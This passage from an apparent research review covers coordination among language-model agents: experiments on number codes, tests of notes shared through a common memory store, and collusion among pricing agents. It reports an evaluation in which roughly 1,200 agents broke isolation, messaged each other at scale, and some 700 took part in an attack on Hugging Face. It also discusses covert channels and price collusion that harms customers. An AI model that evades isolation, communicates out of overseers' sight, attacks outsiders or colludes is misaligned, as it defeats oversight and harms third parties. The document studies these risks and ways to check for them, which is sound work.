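A shared instruction can reduce these failures. When Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine tasks and GPT-5.2 in five. But the instruction also made agents take the safe option in games where they had time to establish a convention.

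### Checking that agents cannot communicate

A theorist can assume that agents exchange no messages, but someone running language-model agents has to make sure that nothing they share can carry a message, and even a string of numbers might. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs could exchange English messages, some could exchange nothing, and some were told to communicate with ten numbers that had no preset meaning. Other agents produced numbers without being told to communicate, and in another condition the experimenters supplied random numbers. They ran each combination 50 times as a single round and 20 times as a ten-round game.

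Numbers that agents were told to send as messages were much less random than numbers they produced without that instruction. On a scale where 1 is completely random, the messages scored between 0.39 and 0.54 in single rounds, compared with about 0.96 for the other numbers. But less random numbers don't necessarily convey information. In a game where both players earn 5 by cooperating, the number 5 made up 65% of the messages in single rounds and 83% in repeated games, and a message that is nearly always the same carries little information.

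The number codes also had limited effects on play. Over ten rounds, the rise and fall of cooperation among pairs who used them had a correlation of 0.49 with that of pairs who used English, compared with 0.44 for pairs who exchanged nothing. The agents had explicit instructions to communicate, so the experiment doesn't show that models invent number codes spontaneously.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) looked for coordination that nobody had requested. In each run, four copies of a model received short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and did not mention other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had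 to report the product of the two sums. The answer was 34 × 39 = 1,326, but neither agent had the other's number.

A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original program. The table gives the number of valid runs in which any agent read another agent's entry, and in which both halves of the pair answered correctly.

| Model | Read another's entry | Both right | Replication: read | Replication: both right |
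|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
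| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The replication could not measure GPT-5.4 because replies in the wrong format invalidated 49 of the model's 50 runs. The pattern otherwise replicated well, although GPT-5.4 mini coordinated noticeably less.

To confirm that the shared store was responsible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with an identical prompt. GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the original program and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt one.

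The sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" in the prompt mattered almost as much. Every agent in these later tests looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. With the sentence, Astra's agents looked again after their partners had written something. Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both programs.

The setting made this kind of coordination fairly easy. The tasks named both missing values, which gave agents a ready-made focal point. An agent that saved its result under the obvious label left it where its partner would look. With the second researcher's own wording, which left agents to choose where to save things, both agents in Astra's pairs gave the right answer in only 13 of 50 runs, and pairs of most other models almost never did. That version also had different reasoning settings and stricter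 rules about reply format, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether different models would find each other's notes.

Isolation failed on a much larger scale in July 2026, during an evaluation in which OpenAI meant to keep each agent separate from the others. METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR lacked data on a small part of the communication and relied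 heavily on AI agents to analyse the rest.

These agents talked to each other at length, so they were not coordinating without communication. The incident is a reason to check that agents are separate before attributing their success to focal points or shared habits. Abrahamsson and colleagues' private store is a good model for such a check because it changed only what the agents could reach.

### Behaviour without a motive

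In the theory, an agent contributes because the benefit to it outweighs the burden. A language model may instead follow a habit from training or a phrase in its prompt. One test is to change the payoffs but keep the wording the same. Several models in the shared-target game failed this test by contributing even when missing the target carried no risk. Another test is to change only the wording. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the light's two settings "red" and "blue", GPT models paid to show Bob the animal more often, and Qwen3-14B paid less often.

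Telling agents what personality to have can affect cooperation more than letting them communicate. Buscemi and colleagues told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. In single rounds of Snowdrift, one of their games, adding a selfish player greatly reduced cooperation, while no form of communication made a discernible difference.

In the shared-memory experiment, Astra's agents saved their half of the answer in every run with a reminder to check again, even when the store was private and nobody else could read it. Without the reminder, they wrote in 28 and 23 of 50 runs with a shared store, and in 27 and 20 with a private one. An agent that keeps notes for itself would behave this way, so an observer could easily mistake this habit for generosity towards a partner.

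The agents' written reasoning mostly fits this explanation. In the original runs, 381 agents from the interdependent pairs read another agent's entry, and only 21 of them, none of them Astra's, referred to another party in their reasoning. The equal rates of writing are stronger evidence, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision.

Apparent free riding can also be innocent. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half of the answer in 100 original runs, so its partner had nothing to use. When the experimenters put the partner's half in the store in advance, Gemini found it and answered correctly every time. It took from the store without contributing, but it had no information that it had a partner, so saving the number had no apparent purpose.

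"Cooperation" and "free riding" therefore describe what these agents do but explain little about why. If an agent is following a habit, adding a sentence to its prompt may change its behaviour much more than a larger bonus or the threat of punishment. Some models do weigh payoffs, as o1-mini apparently did in the public goods game, so a designer has to test each model.

### Teamwork and collusion

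The same analysis applies whether or not outsiders want the group to succeed. Sellers who keep prices high and agents who keep a server running both need to choose compatible actions and have a reason to do their part. The sellers' success harms their customers, who therefore have an interest in making the sellers' coordination fail.

There is a good argument that silent collusion is fragile, because sellers must settle on the same high price and predict how the others would respond if one of them undercut it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, explains that both are easier when rivals use the same decision rule, so differences between models should weaken collusion. The warehouse-door example shows how large the effect could be. If two high prices are equally obvious targets, two sellers whose shared model picks one of them 90% of the time will choose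 the same price 82% of the time, compared with 18% if their models favor different prices equally strongly.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that firms also differ in their prompts, what they know and how often they update their models. Noisy prices and many sellers make collusion even harder.

One reply is that shared training data may make messages unnecessary. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including text about pricing, and may arrive at the same price separately. The cat-and-dog game is a reason for caution, since models from different companies differed on which convention was natural. But those conventions were arbitrary, whereas one price may stand out because it earns the sellers the most.

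*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested markets with more than two sellers and models from different vendors. It found that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion, which counts against relying on differences between models to prevent it. One seller came to lead on price and others followed, although nobody had told them who should lead. With a leader, sellers don't all need to have the same price in mind at the start, but they do need to see the leader's price, which the shared result alone would not tell them.

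Sellers may also have a channel that nobody has noticed. If several firms' pricing agents used a service that stored their notes together, one agent could find another's intended price, just as Astra's agents found their partner's half of a sum. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested only copies of one model doing arithmetic, so their results don't show that this happens in markets. Shared storage is also easier to guard against than shared training, because a firm can give its agent a private store but can't remove what the agent has in common with its rivals' agents.

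Steps that help a team coordinate are therefore often the ones to avoid among competitors. A designer who wants agents to match can give them the same model, common labels and a shared data store, and can number them when they need to differ. Someone who wants sellers to compete can give them separate data stores and different models, but different models may not be enough. In the pricing study, a single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were, so a leading seller's choice of model may matter more than the number of different models in the market.
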